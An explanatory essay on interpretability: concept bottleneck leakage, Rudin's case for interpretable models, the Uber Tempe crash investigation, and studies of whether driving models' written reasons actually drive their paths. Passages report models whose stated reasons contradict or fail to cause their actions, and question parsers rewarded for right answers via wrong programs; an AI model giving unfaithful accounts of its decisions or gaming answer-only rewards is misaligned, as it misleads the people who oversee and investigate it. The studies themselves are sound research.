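A radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image and changes the spur's score to 0. The model's diagnosis then drops from grade 2 to grade 1, which shows her that it would not have given grade 2 without the spur.

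Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections helped with birds too, but that result is optimistic because every bird of a species had the same recorded attributes, so a correction could supply facts about the species that were not true of the bird in the photograph.

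Correcting the concepts does not always help. When the team set λ to 0.01 on the knee task, which gave the concepts little weight in training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. The neurons were still labeled with concept names, but f was using their values for something else.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information that does not belong to the concept, and f uses it to predict the label. Training can encourage this. In the knee example, suppose a cyst should raise the severity by half a grade, but cysts are not on the list of concepts. In joint training, g could learn to score bone spurs as 2.1 instead of 2 whenever the X-ray shows a cyst. If λ is 1 and training uses squared errors, this adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the concept error. If f has hidden layers, it can learn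 to treat 2.1 differently from 2 and remove 0.5², or 0.25, from the label error. A radiologist would see nothing odd about a score of 2.1, and if she corrected it to 0, she would unknowingly remove the information about the cyst as well.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong signs of leakage on the same X-rays. They trained models with one concept each. For one of the concepts, a predictor that received the radiologist's true score had a typical error of 0.80. The independent model's error was 0.79, but the joint model's was only 0.47, not much worse than its 0.42 with all ten concepts. A single finding could not have made the joint model's predictions that accurate, so its score must have carried other information about the knee.

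Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heat maps for the bird concepts and found that "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. This evidence is weaker because of the general problems with heat maps, and the team acknowledged that the mapping methods might have caused this result.

They suggested that independent training might be the only kind that works as intended. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that information can leak even if g learns the concepts without access to the label. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no. A model that used only these answers could do no better than guess, but the sequential model was right 69% of the time.

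This was possible because g produces probabilities rather than plain answers. A handwritten 9 may look a little more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher score for 4. The scores therefore contain some information about the digit's shape, which f can use to guess whether the digit is odd.

A second experiment tested a joint model with an incomplete list of concepts. The data had three independent yes-or-no properties, and the label was "yes" if at least two of them were "yes". Someone who knows only two of the properties can be sure of the label when they agree, which is half the time, and has to guess otherwise, which gives an AUC of 0.875. A joint model with neurons for only those two concepts reached 0.999, so those neurons must also have carried information about the third property. The team could predict the missing property from either neuron alone with an AUC of about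 0.75.

Adding a spare neuron for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the neuron did not reliably learn that concept. Removing correlations between concepts did not solve it either, because two values can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

### Attempts to stop the leak

One remedy for leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept instead of a probability. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the label. The model was still highly accurate when it used probabilities, which only leakage could explain, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should, when it used yes-or-no answers. To keep some measure of uncertainty, the method runs the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and averages the yes-or-no answers. However, Mahinpei and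 colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about an image, so this remedy may not be enough when the list of concepts is long.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make a model less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that identifies men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Researchers have therefore developed ways to measure leakage directly. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate how much extra information the concept values carry, though they tested their measure mainly on synthetic data.

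A low score on such a measure can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more their predicted concepts revealed about the label than the true concepts did. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs that represent concepts in richer ways scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts, so it had no bottleneck through which extra information could leak. The comparison used only one training run per design.

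*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that the richer designs, which use a list of numbers for each concept, may be less interpretable than the standard one. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues instead, in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model with no leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a strict model identified 47.6% of species correctly, while one with an extra 500 unlabelled neurons identified 73.3%.

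Such a model may ignore the named concepts and rely on the unlabelled neurons. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a penalty for errors the model makes after someone replaces all the named concepts with their true values. The model then has to use the concepts well, and the unlabelled neurons supply what the concepts leave out. Correcting concepts made the model more accurate with the penalty but had little effect without it.

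He also compared the five largest weights that each model used to recognise a species. On average, the strict and the leaky model shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two strict models trained from different starting points. This shows that the named concepts matter to the leaky model, but not that they explain most of its decisions, because hundreds of small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The 26-point gain in accuracy came from information that no user can read. A user can correct such a model with confidence but can't treat its list of concepts as a full explanation.

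### Whether readable models must be less accurate

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects as a myth many researchers' assumption that a model people can understand will be less accurate than a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that decisions about matters such as bail and medical treatment should rely on interpretable models, not on black boxes with explanations added afterwards.

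She objects to explanations that come from a second, simpler model trained to imitate the black box. If the simple model agreed with the black box in every case, people could use it instead. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and nobody knows in advance which cases those are. Even a model that agrees closely may base its predictions on different information. A system might predict future arrests from age and criminal record alone, but because these are correlated with race, an imitation could reproduce most of its predictions from race, which would then be a false explanation for them.

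Her main evidence on accuracy comes from data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use, takes more than 130 facts about a person to predict whether police will arrest them again. On data from Broward County in Florida, a computer-generated list of three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

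- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. Short rules also create fewer chances for mistakes. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error.

Rudin adds that being able to understand a model can make it more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but understanding the results let the team find errors in the data and make much larger improvements.

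She also gives a theoretical reason to expect good simple models. A limited amount of data usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. The argument doesn't prove that a simple model exists for a given task or help anyone find one. Rudin acknowledges that the search can be a very hard computing problem and takes expertise many organisations lack.

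Images are a harder test of Rudin's view, because a pixel means nothing on its own. She points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with typical parts of training photographs, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. The eye-scan system and the knee models also support her view, but the bird models do not, and Espinosa Zarlenga's strict model was about a third less accurate than the leaky one. He also notes that models with automatically generated concepts still tend to do worse than opaque networks in their own developers' tests.

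Whether accuracy falls seems to depend on how much of the information needed for the task the concepts contain. Radiologists use the ten knee findings to decide the grade, so the list contains nearly everything the task requires. The twenty-two bird attributes don't contain enough information to distinguish 200 species. Nobody had a list of concepts for predicting a patient's sex from the retina. Rudin is right that people should not assume a loss of accuracy, but one can occur.

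Leakage is another problem for her argument. She recommends interpretable models because their explanations are faithful to what they compute, which is true of three written rules but not necessarily of a neural network with named concepts. The concepts can give a misleading picture of what the network computes, just as a separate explanation can.

Rudin proposes two laws. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She concedes that this ban could discourage companies from useful work if applied too broadly. The other would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This weaker law seems easier to defend, because developers would have to measure the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability instead of assuming it. De Fauw and colleagues made such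 a measurement when they trained networks without the map.

### A language model built from concepts

The company Guide Labs claims that the approach also works for language models. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, earlier proposed the randomisation test for heat maps. His post *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024; updated March 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that the company trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of text.

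Before Steerling-8B predicts each piece of text, it rebuilds its internal state as a sum of three parts. The first comes from about 33,000 concepts that the company named in advance, the second comes from about 100,000 that the model formed during training, and the third is a remainder that belongs to no concept. The final step only multiplies and adds, so software can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to the result. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept. Adebayo reports that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs reduced those outputs from 80% to 29%.

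The company used another AI system to label the training text. This avoids the cost of human labelling, but the concepts are only as good as that system's labels.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) claims that interpretability improves as models grow. When the company increased training computation by a factor of a thousand, its models detected concepts more accurately, kept them apart better, and passed more of each prediction through them, and the concepts matched their human labels more closely. Models with concepts had a slightly higher loss than models without them, but the gap did not widen with size.

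On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Two models of similar size that used about twice as much computation, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, averaged 48.2% and 49.3%. Models that used four to sixteen times as much averaged between 60.0% and 67.3%. These comparisons cannot show how much the concepts alone reduce performance, because the models also differ in their data and training. The company's paired experiments, with and without concepts, are better evidence of that effect.

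All these figures come from the developer, and better scores on its four measures would not rule out leakage. If concepts carried more hidden information as models grew, a larger share of each prediction would pass through them, which would look like progress. An outside team could check for this by replacing concept values with correct human labels, as researchers have done with X-rays and birds, and testing whether the predictions stay accurate. The exact contributions also cover only the last step, so they can show that the concept "state elections" made a word more likely, but not how earlier layers detected that the text was about state elections.

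## Driving systems built from modules or as one network

The eye-scan system passes a single readable map from one network to another. Many self-driving cars pass readable outputs along a longer chain of modules. A perception module turns sensor readings into a list of named objects, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planning module chooses the car's path. When a car built this way killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators could read what the modules had passed to one another and see which steps had gone wrong and when, to a tenth of a second.

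### The collision in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data from Uber, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of what the software recorded.

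The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, which listed the places where the car had already seen it, and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, the system normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would keep travelling along that lane, while an object labelled "other" had no goal.

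Whenever an object's label changed, the system ignored its tracking history. Suppose a car detects an object 6 metres to the left of its path and, one second later, 4.5 metres to the left. The object is approaching at 1.5 metres per second and will reach the path in three more seconds. If the label changes at the second detection, the system treats the object as a new one 4.5 metres from the path, with no record of its movement. If the new label is "other", the system also predicts that the object will stay there.

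This happened to the woman in Tempe several times. In the table, "ignored" means that the label had just changed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | first detection | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | none yet | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | ignored | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | used | along the lane to the car's left |
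| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | ignored at each switch | switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | ignored | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | used | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | ignored | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | ignored | in the car's lane |

The driving system never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, and it first predicted that she would be in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact. It then planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible, and the system identified an emergency.

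Two more engineered rules now delayed the braking. Uber's engineers had limited the car's deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the system waited one second before acting, to check that the hazard was real and give the operator time to take over. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, if braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the collision, the car would sound a warning and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

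The one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the warning sounded. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of how much each mistake mattered. When the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own limits. When it recognised the emergency, it was about 22 metres away. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because under the 5 m/s³ limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The delay therefore probably mattered less than the wrong predictions before it.

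The software was only part of the cause of the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The agency also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, among other things. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

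### What the modules revealed

The investigators could trace the failure without training a probe or guessing what a hidden value meant, because the modules passed each other objects with labels, positions and predicted paths. At 1.5 seconds, for instance, the label was "other". Under the system's written rules, an object with that label had no goal and an object whose label had changed had no history, so the system predicted that the object would stay still.

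Uber's engineers could also see from the trace what to repair. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, they changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. They also removed the one-second delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase (to 20 m/s³), allowed emergency braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and left Volvo's system switched on. Uber then ran a new version of the software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before that time.

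This rerun changed many things in the system at once, including some that the investigators did not list, so it can't show which change would have saved the woman. Keeping her history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had stayed the same long enough for the system to use her most recent positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. However, the history it used at those moments covered only a fraction of a second.

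The timeline does not explain why the label kept changing. One passage in the NTSB's crash report attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. But the report also notes that the system could label people as pedestrians away from crosswalks, and might even predict that they would cross if the label persisted. The design therefore explains the wrong path prediction better than the wrong label. It also doesn't explain why the system switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

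Modern cars generally use trained networks to classify objects, so explaining a label would require examining the classifier's internal workings. Engineers could edit the recorded lidar points, for example by deleting the bicycle and leaving the woman, and check whether the label stopped changing. The Tempe investigators had the variables and the written rules that connected them, but not the algorithm that produced the labels.

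### From camera to steering

An end-to-end driving system replaces the chain of modules with one jointly trained network. In 2016, NVIDIA built an early example that turned images from a car's front camera into steering commands. Engineers trained it to imitate the steering in recordings of human drivers. It had only layers of activations between the image and the steering angle, with no list of objects or predicted paths. Tesla and the British company Wayve now describe their driving systems as end-to-end, though these use much larger networks and several cameras.

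If a car steered by a network like NVIDIA's early one had hit the woman in Tempe, its records would have contained the camera pictures, the steering commands and millions of unlabelled activations. Researchers would have needed probes and interventions to find out whether the network had detected her and whether that affected the steering. The screen in a Tesla draws nearby cars and people, but a passenger still cannot tell from it whether the network uses the same information to drive.

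Engineers have good reasons to give up readable handoffs, which carry only what their designers thought the next module would need. If a classifier scores an object as 40% vehicle, 35% bicycle and 25% other but passes on only the word "vehicle", the next module gets no information about how uncertain that label was. A small change in the evidence could also swap the top two scores and change the label to "bicycle". An end-to-end network can pass on all of this uncertainty.

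Errors also accumulate along a chain of modules. If three modules are each right in 99% of cases, and each needs correct input from the one before, the chain is right in only about 97%.

Separate training is also a problem because a perception module that learns only to label objects may treat confusing a pedestrian with a bin as no worse than confusing a bush with a bin. In joint training, backpropagation carries the error in the car's path back to the layers that process the images, so these layers learn to make the distinctions that matter most for driving.

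*UniTeD* (2026) provides some experimental support for this argument. A version that combined perception and planning scored 2.8 points higher on a driving test than one that kept them separate. The paper attributes the gain to losing less information and accumulating fewer errors, which is plausible, but the score alone cannot confirm it.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) makes the same case for removing hand-made interfaces. It also concedes that end-to-end systems are still fragile in rare, dangerous situations, for which they have few training examples. A woman walking a bicycle across a dark road is one such situation.

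### Readable outputs inside one network

Some designs keep the modules but train them together. UniAD, which won the best paper award at a leading computer vision conference in 2023, uses a single network to detect and track objects, map the road, predict movements, estimate which areas other objects will occupy, and plan the car's path. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a conceptual turning point because it organises the earlier tasks around the final plan instead of treating each as a goal in itself.

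*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes how UniAD's parts pass information to one another through queries. A query is a list of learned numbers that can represent, for example, one tracked car. The network can turn these numbers into a box around the car or an arrow for its expected path, which people can inspect. But a query contains more information than the box or arrow shows, and the planner may use that other information, whereas in the Tempe car the label itself determined which rules applied.

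The boxes are therefore more like the output of a probe than like the tissue map in the eye-scan system. Their advantage over an ordinary probe is that engineers trained the network to produce them, so the information must be present in a form the network can easily read. To show that the planner uses this information, researchers would have to change a query so that the box moves, then check whether the planned path avoids the new position.

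The layout also affects how closely the plan is connected to the readable outputs. The 2026 survey mentions a successor, PARA-Drive, that runs its tasks in parallel to operate in real time. A planner that runs at the same time as the detector cannot use the detector's finished list of objects, although both may rely on the same earlier layers.

UniAD's early results are weak evidence of how well it would have driven. As of January 2024, researchers had demonstrated it only in open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with a recorded one. In a closed-loop test, the system controls the car, so a small mistake changes its next sensor input and can lead to larger mistakes.

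### Cars that write out reasons

More recent systems describe their decisions in sentences. EMMA, a research model from the robotaxi company Waymo, writes a four-part rationale before it outputs the points of its path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write one sentence that connects a decision to its cause, such as stopping for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. These are vision-language-action models, which combine a language model that can process images with a part that controls movement.

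In the design described in *Alpamayo-R1*, the language model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent movements, then writes its reason for the driving decision. A second network, the path decoder, then produces 64 points along the car's path, one for each tenth of a second ahead. NVIDIA created training examples by combining automatic labelling with human checks. It then used reinforcement learning to reward good reasons and paths consistent with them.

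NVIDIA claims that its model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases when it wrote reasons than a version that produced only paths, and left the road 35% less often in simulation. Reinforcement learning made the reasons and paths 37% more consistent with each other by the company's measure. If these figures are right, writing reasons did not make the car drive worse. But a reason can be consistent with a path without causing it, because both may follow from the same images.

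The design allows this. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that Alpamayo's path decoder can read the language model's stored values for the pictures, the car's movements and the instructions, as well as for the written reason. Most of the information can therefore reach the decoder without passing through the written reason, unlike in a concept bottleneck, where all of it has to pass through the concepts.

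Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasons of four models and measured how far the planned path moved. They deleted the reason, replaced it with dots, swapped in a decision from another scene, or changed what the decision said. Since any change of wording might have some effect, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The table shows each average effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking out the cameras.

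| Model | Reason deleted | Dots instead | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% |

(ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes from the other three.)

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. A false decision changed its path, while deleting the reason had hardly more effect than rewording it. The model therefore seems to need the reason very little in normal driving, but a wrong reason can mislead it. AutoVLA and ORION responded mostly to whether ordinary text was present, and much less to its meaning.

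Manalu and colleagues describe the connection between reasons and driving as weak, but their comparison with blank cameras is demanding. A driver who suddenly went blind would also change course much more than one who received a single piece of bad advice. An effect of 19% is large enough for a false reason to matter on the road.

### Matching words that have no influence

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber AV Labs found an even sharper difference between two of these models in the driving-simulator tests reported in *VLADriveBench*. ORION looked more trustworthy when judged by how often its text matched its changes in speed. Its match rate was at least 74% in every type of scene, while Alpamayo-1.5's fell as low as 13% as it approached a stopped car. This was partly due to timing, because Alpamayo often slowed to a crawl early and then kept generating instructions to slow down.

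Interventions reversed this ranking. ORION's text affected its driving, but not through its meaning. The team took a text that ORION had written when it braked and inserted it when the road was empty. This shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres.

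Inserting a sentence about a nonexistent car into Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning shortened the distance it planned to travel over two seconds by 0.391 metres, and inserting an instruction to speed up lengthened it by 0.083 metres. These small changes added up when the model controlled the simulated car. After 5.9 seconds, the car with the false reason had travelled 20.1 metres less. On another route, the model kept describing obstacles that weren't there and got stuck in all four attempts, but it finished all four with an inserted reason to accelerate. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing, so the insertion method did not cause these effects.

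The simulator's images differ from the real roads on which NVIDIA trained Alpamayo, so the model may have relied less on its cameras and more on the text. The team regards the effect sizes as upper limits. Both studies found that the text's meaning matters for Alpamayo-1.5 and hardly at all for ORION, although one describes Alpamayo's text as strongly causal and the other describes the connection as weak.

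Both studies found that text had less influence on the older Alpamayo-R1 than on Alpamayo-1.5. Both teams suggest this may be because Alpamayo-1.5 received reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues treat that as the only difference between the models, but Nguyen and colleagues say that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison cannot show which change caused the difference.

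### Checking the reason that the car gave

Inserting a false reason shows how text can affect a model's path, but not whether the model's own reason was true. Manalu and colleagues therefore took scenes where a model's text gave its direction as left or right, and checked which side its path ended on. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's matched in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another.

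These figures may include false contradictions. If the road bends to the left, a car can nudge right within its lane and still end up further left, which this test would count as a contradiction. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so its text and its path might agree because both follow that instruction. Even so, AutoVLA's text predicts its direction well, although the content of that text has little effect. Alpamayo's text predicts direction badly, but its content has more effect.

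The same team edited the pictures to remove the object given in a model's stated reason and fill in the background. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the models' reasons depend on what is in the pictures. But the models' paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's output first described moving right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, the output described moving left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

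*What Do They See?* (2026) removed objects from scenes and followed the effects through Alpamayo 1. Some removals changed the path substantially but hardly changed the values at the last position before the path decoder. The researchers conclude that the information reached the decoder another way. This fits a decoder that can read the stored image values directly.

Good answers to questions about a scene don't guarantee good driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about which objects affect a car's behaviour. They distinguish, for example, between a green light that allows the car to proceed, a pedestrian who would matter only if she stepped into the road, and a parked car that doesn't matter at all. Of the ten driving models and three general ones tested, the best answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance.

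The team also asked models to plan a path for an altered scene, such as one where a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Many reacted too strongly or kept to their original path, and models that answered the questions better did not plan more accurate paths. Nobody could record what a driver would have done in these imagined scenes, so the correct paths came from an AI system and automatic checks, which makes the exact scores less certain.

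If an Alpamayo car hit someone, investigators could read its stated reason for what it did. To find out whether that reason had influenced the car, they would have to rerun the scene with the reason changed, and then with the person removed from the camera images. After the Tempe crash, investigators could look up the rule that made the car treat a walking woman labeled "other" as a stationary object, because people had written that rule.

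## Question answering with a readable program or an external memory

Engineers can also write the rules of a question-answering system by hand and use trained networks only to interpret the picture and the question. The system then answers by running an ordinary program, which a person can follow line by line. Another approach gives a network a large memory with numbered rows, and training determines what goes into them.

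### A table, a program and a worked question

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes NS-VQA, a system with three parts. A scene parser, made of trained networks, finds the objects in a picture and lists their shapes, colours, sizes, materials and positions in a table. Another network translates the question into a program, a sequence of operations from a fixed set. Ordinary Python code then runs the program on the table, without access to the picture.

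The team tested NS-VQA on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A computer also generated the questions from 90 templates, so each one comes with a correct program. A typical question would be "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?" For an invented picture with six objects, the scene parser might produce this table, in which a lower position is further left:

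| Object | Shape | Colour | Size | Material | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cube | red | large | rubber | −2.4 |
| 2 | cylinder | red | small | metal | −1.1 |
| 3 | cube | red | small | metal | −0.6 |
| 4 | cube | green | small | rubber | 0.2 |
| 5 | sphere | blue | large | metal | 0.8 |
| 6 | cube | red | small | rubber | 1.9 |

The program has seven steps, and each one works on the result of the step before.

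| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the whole scene | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | Keep the spheres | 5 |
| 3 | Check that there is only one | object 5 |
| 4 | Find everything to its left | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | Keep the red objects | 1, 2, 3 |
| 6 | Keep the cubes | 1, 3 |
| 7 | Count them | 2 |

Suppose the scene parser had mistaken object 3 for a cylinder. The first five results would be the same, but step 6 would return only object 1, and the answer would be 1. A user who compared the table with the picture could find the mistake, correct one word and run the program again.

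The listed operations are the ones that produced the answer, so this trace is faithful and no probe is needed to show it. Concept leakage is also much less of a danger than in a concept bottleneck model, because leakage requires a later network that has learned to use the hidden information, and code that checks whether an entry is "red" cannot use it.

The trace does not explain the answer when the program is faulty. If an operation receives the wrong type of input, such as a number instead of a list of objects, the code raises an error and the system picks a random answer from the last operation's possible outputs.

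### Right answers from wrong programs

NS-VQA answered 99.8% of the questions in CLEVR's validation set correctly after its question parser had learned from 270 example programs, three for each template. People score 92.6%. Accuracy fell to 89.5% with 180 examples and to 74.4% with 90. Several earlier systems had used all 700,000 programs in the training data.

The question parser was first trained on the 270 programs, then on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever its program gave the right answer. The scene parser also needed 4,000 pictures with every object outlined and labelled. These labels were easy to obtain because the software that drew the pictures could supply them.

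Rewarding only the answer can encourage bad programs, since a wrong program can still give the right answer. Yi and colleagues found that an earlier system, IEP, often reached right answers through long, wrong programs. Even after training on 9,000 example programs, IEP recovered the correct program for only about half the questions. NS-VQA recovered 88% with 500 examples and nearly all with 9,000. Since NS-VQA answered almost perfectly with just 270 examples, some of those answers probably came from programs that differed from the correct one. Some differences are harmless, such as selecting the cubes before the red objects. But if a program reaches the right number by luck, its trace accurately shows a method that is wrong.

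### Learning what "cube" means from answers

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes NS-CL, a system that learned from pictures, questions and answers, without example programs or labels for colour or shape. It answered 98.9% of CLEVR questions correctly and recovered more than 99.9% of the programs.

NS-CL describes each object with a list of learned numbers instead of a row of words. It also learns a list of numbers for each concept, such as "cube". To decide whether an object is a cube, it first applies a learned operation that extracts the object's shape, then measures how closely the result points in the same direction as the list for "cube":

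probability of "cube" = σ((cos(shape of object, cube) − γ) / τ)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, γ and τ are constants, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The program then works with probabilities, so step 6 in the example above might return 0.97 for object 1, 0.04 for object 2 and 0.92 for object 3 instead of a definite list. Backpropagation can therefore carry an error in the final answer back through the program and adjust what the system treats as red or as a cube. It cannot adjust the choice of operations this way, so the question parser tries programs and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

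At the start, the system can neither recognise a cube nor parse a question, so a wrong answer gives little indication of what to change. Mao and colleagues therefore started with short questions about single objects, such as "What's the color of the cylinder?", in scenes of at most three objects. They then moved on to questions about spatial relations and finally to longer questions, an order they found essential.

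NS-CL also needed fewer pictures. With a tenth of the training pictures it still scored 98.9%, while two networks that matched it on the full set fell to 67.3% and 54.2%. It learned the meanings of words like "red" and "left" from training, but people wrote its set of operations, such as filtering and counting. It also relied on an object detector that had learned from 4,000 pictures with a box drawn around every object.

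### A memory with numbered rows

In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016), Graves, Wayne and colleagues also let training determine the format of the memory. Their differentiable neural computer (DNC) connects a recurrent network, called the controller, to a matrix M. The controller can store a list of numbers in each row of the matrix.

To read, the controller gives every row a weight between 0 and 1 and receives the weighted sum of the rows:

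r = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₙMₙ

The differentiable neural computer (DNC) reads a weighted blend of memory rows, whereas a conventional computer would fetch exactly one. Blending ensures that a small change in the weights makes a small change in the result, which backpropagation requires.

The controller can choose the weights by content. It outputs a key k, a list of numbers as long as a row, and the memory gives more weight to rows that resemble the key:

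wᵢ = exp(β cos(k, Mᵢ)) / the sum of exp(β cos(k, Mⱼ)) over all rows j

The controller also sets a number β, which determines how sharply the weights concentrate on the best match. The table shows an invented example with three memory rows, a key of (1, 0) and a β of 10.

| Row | Content | Cosine with the key | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.05 |

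The controller receives (1.00, 0.05), which is almost exactly row 1. A key that matches only part of a row can still retrieve the whole row, so the controller can look up a complete fact when it has only part of it.

The weights can also follow the order in which the controller wrote to the rows. A second matrix, L, has an entry Lᵢⱼ close to 1 if the controller wrote to row i immediately after row j. Multiplying the current weights by L shifts them to the row written next. If the controller wrote to row 3, then row 1, then row 2, a read that starts at row 3 moves to row 1 and then to row 2. Multiplying by the transpose of L moves the weights backwards. At every step, the controller sets how much each read uses content, the forward order and the backward order. A separate mechanism tracks which rows are free for new entries.

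### The Underground and the blocks

The team trained DNCs on random networks of points and connections, then tested them, without further training, on the central interchange stations of the London Underground. The DNC received 84 connections in random order, each with a starting station, a destination and a line. In one test, it was given a station and a list of seven lines to take, and had to name every stop. It was right 98.8% of the time. An ordinary recurrent network averaged 37% on the first and easiest stage of the same training and never got past it.

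The log of reads and writes shows how the DNC did this. It first wrote each connection to its own row of memory, then wrote the travel instructions. To answer, one of its two reading mechanisms read the instructions in the order they were written, while the other searched the memory by content. On the last step of one journey, the search key stood for "from Oxford Circus, on the Central line eastbound", with no destination. The best match was the row with the full connection, which gave the answer, Tottenham Court Road.

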